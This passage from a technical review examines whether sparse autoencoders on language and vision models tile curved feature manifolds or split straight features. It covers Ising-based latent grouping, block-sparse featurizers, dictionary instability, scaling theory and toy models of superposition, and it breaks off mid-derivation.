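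Capture surprisingly peaked near k = 4. The 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, so four of them need 10.5 on average. With four active latents, an autoencoder has about one per shape, too few to capture most of them. Bhalla and colleagues' other measure, the Ising couplings, separated the shapes most clearly at k of about 8 to 16, which fits the definition of capture better.

The procedure for choosing latents may also have lowered the scores. Suppose an autoencoder represents a circle with four latents, u, −u, v and −v. The procedure picks u and v, or their opposites. These two directions already span the plane, so the other two add nothing by the procedure's criterion, although they are needed to reconstruct the rest of the circle. With non-negative values, u and v alone reconstruct a quarter of the circle exactly and explain only half of its variance. An autoencoder with a perfect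 four-latent solution could therefore get an R² of 0.5.

### Finding the groups with an Ising model

In a language model, researchers don't know which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues try to recover the groups from which latents fire together, in four steps:

1. They record only whether each latent fires on each sample.
2. They fit the couplings Jᵢⱼ by predicting each latent's firing from that of all the others, with a penalty that limits the number of couplings.
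3. They take the absolute values of the couplings and use a standard clustering algorithm to find groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
4. They keep a group if the values of its latents vary mainly along a few dimensions.

Taking absolute values allows the method to find both captured and shattered shapes.

For example, let latents a₁ and a₂ capture one shape. Both fire on 10% of samples, each fires alone on 2%, and neither fires on 86%. Latents b₁ and b₂ tile another shape. Each fires alone on 10% of samples, both fire on 0.1%, and neither fires on 79.9%. The two shapes are independent. For two latents that depend on no others, the coupling is

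J = ¼ ln [P(both) · P(neither) / (P(only the first) · P(only the second))].

This is ¼ ln 215 = 1.34 for the first pair and ¼ ln 0.08 = −0.63 for the second. The whole matrix is:

| | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | – | 1.34 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1.34 | – | 0 | 0 |
| b₁ | 0 | 0 | – | −0.63 |
| b₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.63 | – |

The two blocks along the diagonal correspond to the two shapes. On the generated data, the blocks matched the planted shapes, and separately decoding each group of latents reproduced the geometry of every type of shape.

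But the matrix would be the same if a₁ and a₂ detected "contract" and "court", and b₁ and b₂ detected "dog" and "bird", with the same firing rates. The check in step 4 also uses the latents' values, but two straight features whose strengths rise and fall together would pass it too.

Bhalla and colleagues chose the Ising model partly to separate latents that share a manifold from latents for concepts that tend to appear together. Their generated data cannot test whether it does so, because they chose the active shapes at random, so no two tend to appear together. They report no test of the method on correlated straight features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's linear generator would be a suitable control because it has 128 trees of mutually exclusive features and no curves. If the method found groups there that looked like manifolds, similar groups in a language model would be weak evidence for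 curved features.

### Results on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the analysis on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders of five designs, most with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They took activations from prompts about nine quantities, including colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. As they added latents, the variance explained rose, levelling off only when they had many more latents than each shape has dimensions. They conclude that all the designs dilute these shapes. The problem with how they choose latents could exaggerate this result, but the activity of individual latents also suggests tiling. Goodfire shows that a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature range and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

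The latents for years are easier to reconcile with the linear hypothesis. Most of the autoencoders learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so fire every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. If the model stores 1987 as the sum of a "1980s" direction and an "ends in 7" direction, an autoencoder should find these latents even if the years don't lie on a curve.

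How an autoencoder divides a shape into tiles also depends on its design. In the plane of the weekdays, TopK autoencoders divided the points by angle, while those with an L1 penalty separated them with straight boundaries. This agrees with *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which argues that each design builds in assumptions about how a model stores concepts, and that these assumptions limit what the autoencoder can detect.

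To test the grouping method, Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and compared five measures of similarity. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three topics most clearly, while the cosine between directions did not separate them. Firing patterns would probably also separate straight features for three unrelated topics, so this comparison tests ways of finding related latents and provides little evidence about curvature.

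Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as possible but unreliable and regard it as a workaround. Goodfire says it is developing designs meant for manifolds.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built autoencoders they call block-sparse featurizers, which select whole groups of latents so that one group can hold an entire shape. Each group, or block, has b latents, and the code contains a list of b numbers, z_g, for each block g. The decoder adds up directions as usual, but the length ‖z_g‖ determines whether a block is active, and an active block can use all b of its numbers. These numbers can be negative, so a block of two latents can reach every point of a circle.

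The three versions differ in how they compute the code:

- The vanilla version has a separate linear encoder. It keeps the k blocks with the greatest length and sets the others to zero.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k longest blocks. The directions within each block must be perpendicular, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, multiplied by one learned number.
- The group lasso version has a threshold θ for each block and replaces z_g with max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) · z_g. With θ = 1, the block (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (2.4, 3.2), while (0.3, 0.4) becomes zero. Training also penalizes the total length of the blocks.

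Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change its length, so the choice of blocks doesn't depend on which axes the autoencoder learned.

Fel and colleagues derive this approach from a probabilistic model of activations. Each block is active with probability π, the values of an active block are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius R, and the activation contains normally distributed noise with variance σ². The most probable code then minimizes

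½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log [((1 − π)/π) · volume of the ball].

Activating a block adds a penalty of λ, however many of its values are non-zero. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's loss instead penalizes each active latent, which encourages the autoencoder to cover a curve with single directions.

This model assumes that each feature fills a ball in a flat subspace, so nothing in it is curved. It corresponds to the multidimensional linear hypothesis, so researchers have to examine the points inside a block to find out what shape they form.

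The toy experiment had 128 features in 128 dimensions, with four features active in each sample. Half the features were straight segments, and half were shapes of seven other types, which Fel and colleagues call curved although they include flat disks. Together the features need about 237 dimensions, more than the 128 available, so they are in superposition, unlike the 48 shapes in Bhalla and colleagues' experiment.

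For each feature, Fel and colleagues found the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence, and measured how much of the feature's contribution that block reconstructed. For the ordinary autoencoder, they used a group of the best-fitting latents in place of a block, with one latent for each of the feature's dimensions. They trained every method with a range of settings and reported the best result. They also tested two earlier methods with multi-dimensional units, SMixAE and a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA).

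| Method | Mean R² per feature |
|---|---|
| Oracle that knows which subspaces are active | 0.99 |
| Block-sparse featurizers, three versions | 0.93–0.97 |
| MFA, changed to add up several components | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, changed to select blocks and allow negative values | 0.85 |
| SMixAE as published | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 |
| MFA as published | 0.38 |

MFA scored lowest because it models each activation as coming from a single component. It can average several components when the assignment is uncertain, but it cannot add them as this generator does.

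The R² of 0.53 doesn't mean that the TopK autoencoder lost half of the information. If it tiles a circle with 20 latents, all 20 together may reconstruct the circle well even though any two reconstruct little of it. The 0.53 is also an average over straight and curved features. If the autoencoder had recovered every segment perfectly, the mean for the other shapes would be only 0.06.

The experiment shows that blocks suit independent multi-dimensional features. It includes straight features, but no correlated ones. When four straight features often appear together, such as "contract", "court", "judge" and "law", a block of four could combine them, and the researcher would then see one four-dimensional feature where the generator had four directions.

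The same ambiguity affects their results on real vision models. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, block-sparse featurizers described activations in fewer bits than ordinary autoencoders, and blocks of two to four dimensions usually worked best. One reason is that grouping latents into blocks reduces the bits needed to specify which are active. Choosing 4 of 256 blocks takes about 27 bits, while choosing 16 of 1,024 separate latents takes about 116. But this calculation treats all combinations of 16 latents as equally likely. If straight features appear together in predictable ways, a better code would reduce the ordinary autoencoder's disadvantage.

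Fel and colleagues also applied the method to InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which different neurons respond to curved lines at different angles. Each neuron or ordinary latent covered a narrow range of angles, but one block stayed active through the full 360°, and its contribution traced a closed loop. A set of straight features for overlapping ranges of angles would also trace a closed loop, so this result shows that the block describes the angle more compactly, but it doesn't establish how the network stores the angle.

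### Unstable dictionaries

Uncorrelated straight features can also cause the differences between separately trained dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues attribute to manifolds. *Position* (2025), which argues that consistency between runs should be a standard test of autoencoders, used a generator with random directions and 8 active features per sample. With 80 features and 160 latents, the dictionaries had an MCC of 0.95 with the true directions but only 0.77 with each other. Several latents could match the same feature, so different runs learned different sets. With 800 features and 80 latents, the two figures were 0.75 and 0.60. In a smaller test with as many latents as features, TopK autoencoders reached 0.97 with the true directions and a similar figure between runs. The linear hypothesis therefore predicts some instability whenever the number of latents doesn't match the number of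 features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, built a linear generator whose results come closer to what the manifold explanation predicts. It has 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them unrestricted and 20 confined to one plane. Each sample is the sum of 8 directions. They counted a latent as reappearing if another run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The latents for the 80 unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders still recovered much of the shared subspace. A circle would produce the same pattern, even though every feature in this generator is a direction.

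Directions in superposition are typically nearly perpendicular, unlike twenty directions in one plane. One could describe the plane as a single two-dimensional feature, so the result supports the idea that some features share small subspaces. But the result doesn't require curvature, and correlations alone can create such a subspace, as they did for the months in Prieto and colleagues' network.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting points. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but about 10% of latents were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents from different runs again lay in similar subspaces, but by one measure these subspaces had around 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768. A subspace that large could contain many manifolds, or many straight features that are too rare for the autoencoder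 to learn reliably.

The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their descriptions mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable latents, and many of the other unstable latents responded to punctuation or capital letters. If manifolds such as colour or temperature were the main cause of instability, more of the unstable latents would probably concern such quantities. Rarity is a simpler explanation. *Position* found a similar link with frequency in Pythia-160M, where the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent.

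### Steering and descriptions

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that manifolds explain why steering with single latents often works poorly. If normal activations lie on a curve, moving in a single direction leads away from them. For example, adding one unit of the latent for 90° to the point at 0° on a circle of radius one gives a point at 45° with a radius of 1.41. They didn't test this explanation, because their steering experiments moved between average activations rather than along single latents.

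Inaccurate latents would also make steering unreliable, even if every feature were straight. In the earlier experiments on the linear benchmark, the best latents had an average cosine of 0.84 with the true directions. Adding 5 units of such a latent adds 4.2 units of the intended feature and 2.7 units in other directions. If features are correlated, some of those 2.7 units come from related features, so steering towards "animal" also adds a little "dog". Some latents may have little effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off latents in GPT-2's autoencoders, removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower frequency.

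Generated activations have no network to steer, so a test of these explanations would need a network with known straight features. Researchers could then compare steering along the true directions with steering along the learned latents. If steering worked well along the true directions but poorly along the latents, the autoencoder would be the cause of the poor steering.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that a latent for part of a manifold has no clear meaning on its own, so an automatic description of it will fail or mislead. Goodfire's own examples show that this is not always true, since "cold weather" is a sensible description of one end of the temperature range. A latent that fires only in a narrow range should be easy to describe, even if the description leaves out the rest of the curve.

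Correlated straight features can also make latents hard to describe. If an autoencoder merges "contract" and "court" into one latent, a description that mentions only contracts will fail on many texts about courts. The linear benchmark contains no text, but its precision and recall scores measure the same kind of mismatch. These scores were imperfect for every design.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable across runs, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, as they had for Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen autoencoders.

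## Does the number of features learned at each dictionary size reveal manifolds?

If an autoencoder tiles a curved feature, it can use extra latents to tile the curve more finely. A straight feature needs only one latent, so extra latents should go to features the autoencoder has not learned yet. Counting the distinct features learned at each dictionary size might therefore reveal manifolds. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes when an autoencoder gains more from tiling a common manifold than from learning a rarer feature. It finds that manifolds can slow the learning of new features drastically or hardly at all, depending on two exponents that nobody has measured reliably in a language model.

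### Dividing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent fires for only one feature, that its direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The autoencoder's average loss is then a sum with one term per feature:

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … , where n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents for that feature, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the lowest loss, including the sparsity penalty, that nᵢ latents can achieve on that feature. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the features. The assumptions are strong, since perpendicular subspaces rule out superposition, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that features in practice are not perpendicular.

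For a straight feature that is either on or off, the first latent lowers the loss from 1 to the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't lower it further. The best autoencoder with N latents therefore learns the N most common features. If the feature frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss from the unlearned features shrinks like N^(−α).

For a manifold, they assume the loss falls gradually, as L(n) = n^(−β). If β is large, a few latents are enough. If β is small, the loss falls slowly, and adding more latents still reduces it even after thousands.

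They adapted this model from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of data of very different sizes. The error on each cluster falls as a power of the capacity allocated to it, more slowly for clusters with more dimensions. Brill tried 2,000 random divisions of capacity among simulated clusters, and the best were close to the one the theory predicts.

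### When tiling wins

The condition follows in four steps:

1. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. One more latent on feature i lowers it by about pᵢ · β · nᵢ^(−(1+β)), so this quantity must be equal for all learned features.
2. Solving for nᵢ shows that it is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)), and therefore to i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).
3. If the autoencoder learns F features, the rarest of them has about one latent. Feature i then has (F/i)^γ latents, and the commonest has F^γ.
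4. Adding these up gives N = F^γ · (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + F^(−γ)).

If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum in brackets converges as F grows. N then grows like F^γ, so F grows only like N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the share of latents that lead to a new feature tends to zero. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. If β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the sum grows without bound, which makes F proportional to N, and that share approaches (β − α)/(1 + β).

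For example, suppose α is 0.5. If β is 0.2, then γ is 1.25, and an autoencoder that learns 19,800 features uses 19,800^1.25 ≈ 235,000 latents on the most common one. The sum in brackets is about 4.26, so the autoencoder needs a million latents in total. If β is 1, then γ is 0.75, and a million latents are enough for 260,000 features.

| Latents in total | Features learned, β = 0.2 | Latents on the commonest, β = 0.2 | Features learned, β = 1 | Latents on the commonest, β = 1 |
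|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 550 | 2,650 | 2,830 | 390 |
| 1 million | 19,800 | 235,000 | 260,000 | 11,500 |
| 100 million | 760,000 | 22.4 million | 25.3 million | 357,000 |

With β = 0.2, the commonest manifold always takes about a quarter of the latents. With β = 1, its share falls from 4% to 0.4%. (The formula n^(−β) gives a feature with one latent the same loss as a feature with none, so strictly a feature needs two or three latents before it is worth learning. Correcting for this roughly halves the feature counts but doesn't change how they grow.)

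One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and left the others straight. When β was far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned 3 million features, and about 97 million latents went to that manifold.

### Circles and hollow spheres

To measure how quickly the loss falls on actual shapes, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents along the axes can reconstruct a circle exactly, but the total loss kept falling slightly as they added more and levelled off only after dozens.

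The gain comes from a lower penalty on the sum of the latents' values. For a circle of radius one, that sum averages 4/π ≈ 1.27 with four latents along the axes. If an ideal encoder reconstructs each point from the two nearest of 8 evenly spaced directions, the average falls to 1.05, and with 24 directions it falls to 1.006. The sum can never go below 1, so adding more latents soon brings almost no further gain.

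Higher-dimensional spheres take far more latents. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents on hollow spheres of the higher dimensions they tried. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, they measured a β of roughly 0.05 for dimensions 6 to 8.

When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues consider this setting more realistic, since features vary in strength, and call the result probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling.

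The plateau may depend on the encoder, though. A ReLU latent fires when the projection onto its direction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it fires for all angles within 60° at a radius of 2, but never fires at a radius of 0.5. No fixed threshold makes it fire for only a narrow range of angles at every radius. A TopK encoder keeps the most active latents, so it can select them by angle at any radius, and Bhalla and colleagues saw TopK autoencoders divide the weekday plane by angle. The published experiments on spheres cover only ReLU and JumpReLU.

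### Estimates for trained networks

Michaud and colleagues looked for α in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often they fire and measured the slope of log frequency against log rank. The slope was −0.74 for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They read this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponds to one feature. But under their frequency law the slope should be −(1+α), which would make α about −0.26 and −0.43. A negative α is impossible for an endless list of features, because the average number of active features would be infinite. The slopes therefore don't provide a usable estimate. They also note that tiling and other distortions can make the frequencies of latents differ from those of features.

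Michaud and colleagues' other estimate, which they call highly speculative, takes α from the rate at which language models improve with size. Published values are 0.07 and 0.34. Both exceed the 0.05 measured on hollow spheres, so scaling would be pathological if common features were hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. It would not be pathological if the features varied in strength and the encoders behaved as in the toy experiments. They leave the question open.

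Michaud and colleagues also examined the latents' directions, because latents that tile a low-dimensional manifold should have very close neighbours. For autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the nearest-neighbour cosines were higher than for random directions, but only 10 to 100 latents in some of the autoencoders had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one they inspected, which had 262,000 latents, every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. They wonder whether the autoencoder had started to tile a manifold there and later shut down one latent in each pair.

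A meaningful fraction of the latents in InceptionV1 had very close neighbours. Some of these may be duplicates, since splitting one latent's value between two identical latents leaves the L1 penalty unchanged.

The lack of close neighbours in Gemma counts against fine tiling of circles and other curves. On a circle, just 26 evenly spaced latents would have neighbours with a cosine of 0.97. It is weaker evidence against tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds, because even 10,000 random directions in an eight-dimensional space have a typical nearest-neighbour cosine of only about 0.94, and evenly spaced directions would be further apart.

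### Splitting without curves

Researchers have long known that latents divide as dictionaries grow, which they call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives an example from earlier work in which a small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that feature splitting gets worse as autoencoders grow. It looks like tiling, because several narrow latents replace a broad one.

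Straight features are enough to cause it. Suppose "dog" and "poodle" have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1 in a text about poodles. Two separate latents would have values that add up to 2. A single latent along "dog plus poodle" would have a value of only 1.41 and reconstruct the activation equally well, so its L1 penalty is lower. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that when a child feature appears only with its parent, the sparsity loss falls steadily as the child's latent takes over the parent's direction. The general "dog" latent then stops firing on poodles.

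*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming how the activations arose. In a dictionary that minimizes squared error plus an L1 penalty, no latent fires only when another latent is already firing, so a hierarchy has to split. Dorrell also shows that extremely wide dictionaries keep dividing the data until each direction from the origin that occurs in it has its own latent.

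A simple hierarchy cannot fully imitate a manifold, because the number of features limits the number of latents. For example, twenty breeds plus "dog" make 21 features, so a dictionary that splits "dog" into breeds has about 21 latents. But if latents can represent combinations of features, there can be far more latents than features. In Leask and colleagues' example, three colours and three shapes make six linear features, but a large autoencoder can learn nine latents such as "blue square", because activating one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two. Ten properties with three values each would give 30 features and 59,049 combinations.

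Linear features resemble a manifold even more closely when their strengths vary. If "blue" and "square" can each be weak or strong, their sums fill a flat wedge containing infinitely many directions, and an autoencoder can tile the wedge just as it tiles an arc.

### What the curves can show

| Features in the data | Distinct features learned with N latents | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, one latent each | N, until all are learned | N^(−α) |
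| Straight, with latents for combinations | fewer than N | depends on the combinations |
| Manifolds, β above α | a fixed share of N | N^(−α) |
| Manifolds, β below α | grows like N^((1+β)/(1+α)) | N^(−β) |

The loss curve is the easiest to measure but the least useful, because it is a power law in three of the four cases and an exponent of 0.2 could be either α or β. Real loss curves may not be power laws. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. The first doubling cut the squared error by 18% and the last by 6%, whereas a power law would cut it by the same share each time. But they trained every size on the same 300 million tokens, so the larger autoencoders may have seen too few examples of rare features.

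The number of distinct features would be more informative, but in a language model nobody knows which latents belong to the same feature, and counting active latents instead can mislead. *ELROND* (2026) trained autoencoders on gradients from an image generator and found that a dictionary 32 times as large had only about six times as many latents that ever fired. This resembles the slow growth of the pathological regime but has a different cause, because 86% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired, whereas an autoencoder that tiles a manifold uses its extra latents.

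Leask and colleagues came closer to counting new features with a method they call stitching. They insert a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and check whether the error falls. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. In GPT-2, inserting a latent usually reduced the error if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder were new compared with an autoencoder half its size. Between autoencoders of equal size, 94% of latents had a match, so differences between training runs cannot explain most of the new ones.

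This threshold can still misclassify tiles. In three dimensions, a latent at equal angles to three perpendicular axes has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, so it would count as new even if the smaller dictionary already covered the space.

The sparsity penalty also affects the count. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* tested networks with 64 hidden neurons on a task whose structure limits the number of meaningful features. With an adequate L1 penalty, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept growing at every size tested, which the paper attributes to splitting.

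### Angles between neighbouring latents

The directions of the latents in a family distinguish tiling from splitting better than the number of latents does. If "dog" and all the breeds are perpendicular and equally strong, the latents for any two breeds, such as "dog plus poodle" and "dog plus Labrador", have a cosine of 0.5, however many breeds the autoencoder learns. When n evenly spaced latents tile a circle, the cosine between neighbours is cos(360°/n), which rises from 0.71 for 8 latents to 0.97 for 24, and opposite latents have a cosine of −1.

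A single high cosine is weak evidence of a manifold, because two breed latents have a cosine of 0.9 if the "dog" part they share is three times as strong as their breed-specific parts. Better evidence would be that the cosines between neighbours approach 1 as the dictionary grows, and that cosines decline in an orderly way with distance along the curve. The number of dimensions the family spans is also a useful check, since 20 breed latents span 20 dimensions while 20 tiles on a circle span only two.

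A wedge filled by two straight features passes both tests, since its tiles also lie close together in a plane. The distribution of activations may help distinguish such a wedge from a continuous quantity. If the two features are independent and each appears in 1% of texts, 99% of the activations that contain a given one lack the other, and so lie on an edge of the wedge. A continuous quantity would normally fill the space between the edges more evenly. If the two features nearly always appear together, this difference disappears too.

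### Scaling across layers

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of scaling, although it did not replicate the allocation experiments. It analysed 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, it estimated how fast the error falls with dictionary size and compared this rate with the activations' intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which one can move locally) and curvature. Together, dimension and curvature explained 83% of the variation between layers in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, when tested on held-out blocks of layers. Formulas based only on a layer's depth did much worse. However, most layers had autoencoders of just two common sizes, and the training budget differed between sizes.

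Zaher and colleagues also generated 150 manifolds with between 4 and 16 dimensions and varying curvature, and trained TopK autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. For the curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. Thirteen flat controls had almost no error.

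These results support the idea that geometry affects scaling, but they don't test whether autoencoders tile manifolds instead of learning rare features. Each autoencoder was trained on a single manifold, so there were no rarer features to learn. The flat controls are also a poor stand-in for the linear hypothesis. Each control is one flat patch of at most 16 dimensions, which an autoencoder with 32 active latents can reconstruct exactly. Under the linear hypothesis, activations are sums of a few features drawn from thousands. These sums fill many flat wedges that meet at angles, so the same measurements could give high dimension and curvature even though every feature is linear.

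## What representations form when networks are trained on generated data?

In the experiments on sparse autoencoders, researchers chose the shape of every feature by hand. Small networks that learned their own representations have formed polygons, circles, separate straight directions, and a code that distinguishes items only by the length of a vector. Some of the circles formed even though every item in the data was a separate feature, so finding a circle is weak evidence for the manifold hypothesis.

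### Independent features

The toy models of superposition that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022 compress a list x of feature values into fewer numbers and then try to restore it:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the learned feature directions. In the basic version, the features are independent of each other and rarely active.

With two features and one dimension, a good solution is W = (1, −1). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then h = 1. The network computes 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, which the ReLU turns into 0. If both features are active, they cancel and the network loses both, but this seldom happens when features are rare.

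The directions of five rare features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. If the directions have length one, a feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to each of its two neighbours, and a negative bias b removes this leakage. The five features are unrelated and their order around the pentagon is arbitrary, even though a plot of their directions looks like a single feature with five values on a cycle.

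In 2023, Chris Olah and Joshua Batson proposed a variant, the feature manifold toy model, in which features form a continuum instead of a list of unrelated ones. Other researchers have since used separate but correlated features, or given the network a task that requires calculation.

### Words that appear together

Prieto and colleagues, whose autoencoder arranged the months in a circle, kept the design of the 2022 toy models but replaced the independent features with words from real text. Each of the roughly 1.8 million samples records which of 10,000 frequent words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. The researchers know every feature exactly, and the correlations between them come from the text.

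The network's output for word i is

ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where fᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the other words. In the 2022 toy models, the sum is mostly noise for the ReLU to filter out. When words are correlated, it can help. Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together. Both could then share a single dimension, with a weight of 0.71 each. When they are present, the output for "Christmas" is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This is exactly right without any filtering, and half of it comes from "December".

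Correlations in real data are weaker, so the network needs both mechanisms. For example, it could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but its reconstructions explained more than half of the word's variance in real samples. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When those words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false signal.

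Sharing dimensions also keeps the weights small. If each word has its own direction of length about one, the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words, here 10,000. If the network projects the data onto m shared patterns, the sum is m, which could be 200. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore favours the shared patterns.

These patterns produced both clusters and cycles:

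- With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by topic, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay brought them back.
- With 1,000 dimensions, seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they appear with on the circle. A linear decoder without a ReLU recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.
- The days of the week formed a cycle in a network trained on a different collection of web text. The clusters and the circle of months also appeared in a small transformer that had to list the words it had read so far.

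The circle of months depended on compression. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the required standard, but 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

A smaller experiment, using twelve yes-or-no features with cyclic correlations, shows the transition more clearly. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs instead, as in the two-feature example above. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to form such pairs with each pair perpendicular to the rest. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction. An autoencoder without a ReLU, which cannot filter out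 interference, kept following the cyclic pattern until it had enough dimensions for every feature.

The data for this experiment do contain an angle, however. The program picks a month, adds a little noise to its position on a circle, and makes each of the twelve features more likely to be active the closer its month is to that position. The result can be correctly described as either twelve correlated features or one angle with twelve noisy indicators. The loss rewards the network for reconstructing the twelve indicators, so the network keeps them separate when it has enough capacity. A network whose loss depended on the angle might not keep them separate.

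The arrangement also doesn't show how well the network represents each item. Prieto and colleagues found topic clusters even among words for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance. The network could place a word near related words even when it couldn't reliably detect whether the word was present.

### Why cyclic statistics produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle mathematically, using word embedding models. These models learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they appear together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. Their association is

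Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The association between two words is zero if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximately equal to the words' association. The main dimensions of the embedding are then the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of M, the matrix of these associations.

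The simplest case has seven items, numbered 0 to 6 around a cycle. Suppose that the association between two items depends only on the number of steps between them. It is C₀ for an item with itself, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ for items one, two and three steps apart. Multiplying M by a vector v gives, for item j,

(Mv)ⱼ = C₀vⱼ + C₁(vⱼ₊₁ + vⱼ₋₁) + C₂(vⱼ₊₂ + vⱼ₋₂) + C₃(vⱼ₊₃ + vⱼ₋₃),

where the numbering wraps around from 6 to 0. Now let vⱼ = cos(2πkj/7) for a whole number k. Since cos(α + δ) + cos(α − δ) = 2 cos α cos δ, every bracket is a multiple of vⱼ, and the equation becomes

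(Mv)ⱼ = λₖvⱼ, with λₖ = C₀ + 2C₁ cos(2πk/7) + 2C₂ cos(4πk/7) + 2C₃ cos(6πk/7).

The cosine is therefore an eigenvector. The same steps show that the sine is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue λₖ. There are seven eigenvectors in total: a cosine–sine pair for each of k = 1, 2 and 3, and a constant vector for k = 0. These eigenvectors are called Fourier modes, and they don't depend on the values of C₀ to C₃.

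In the plane of pair k, item j has the coordinates

√(2λₖ/7) · ( cos(2πkj/7), sin(2πkj/7) ),

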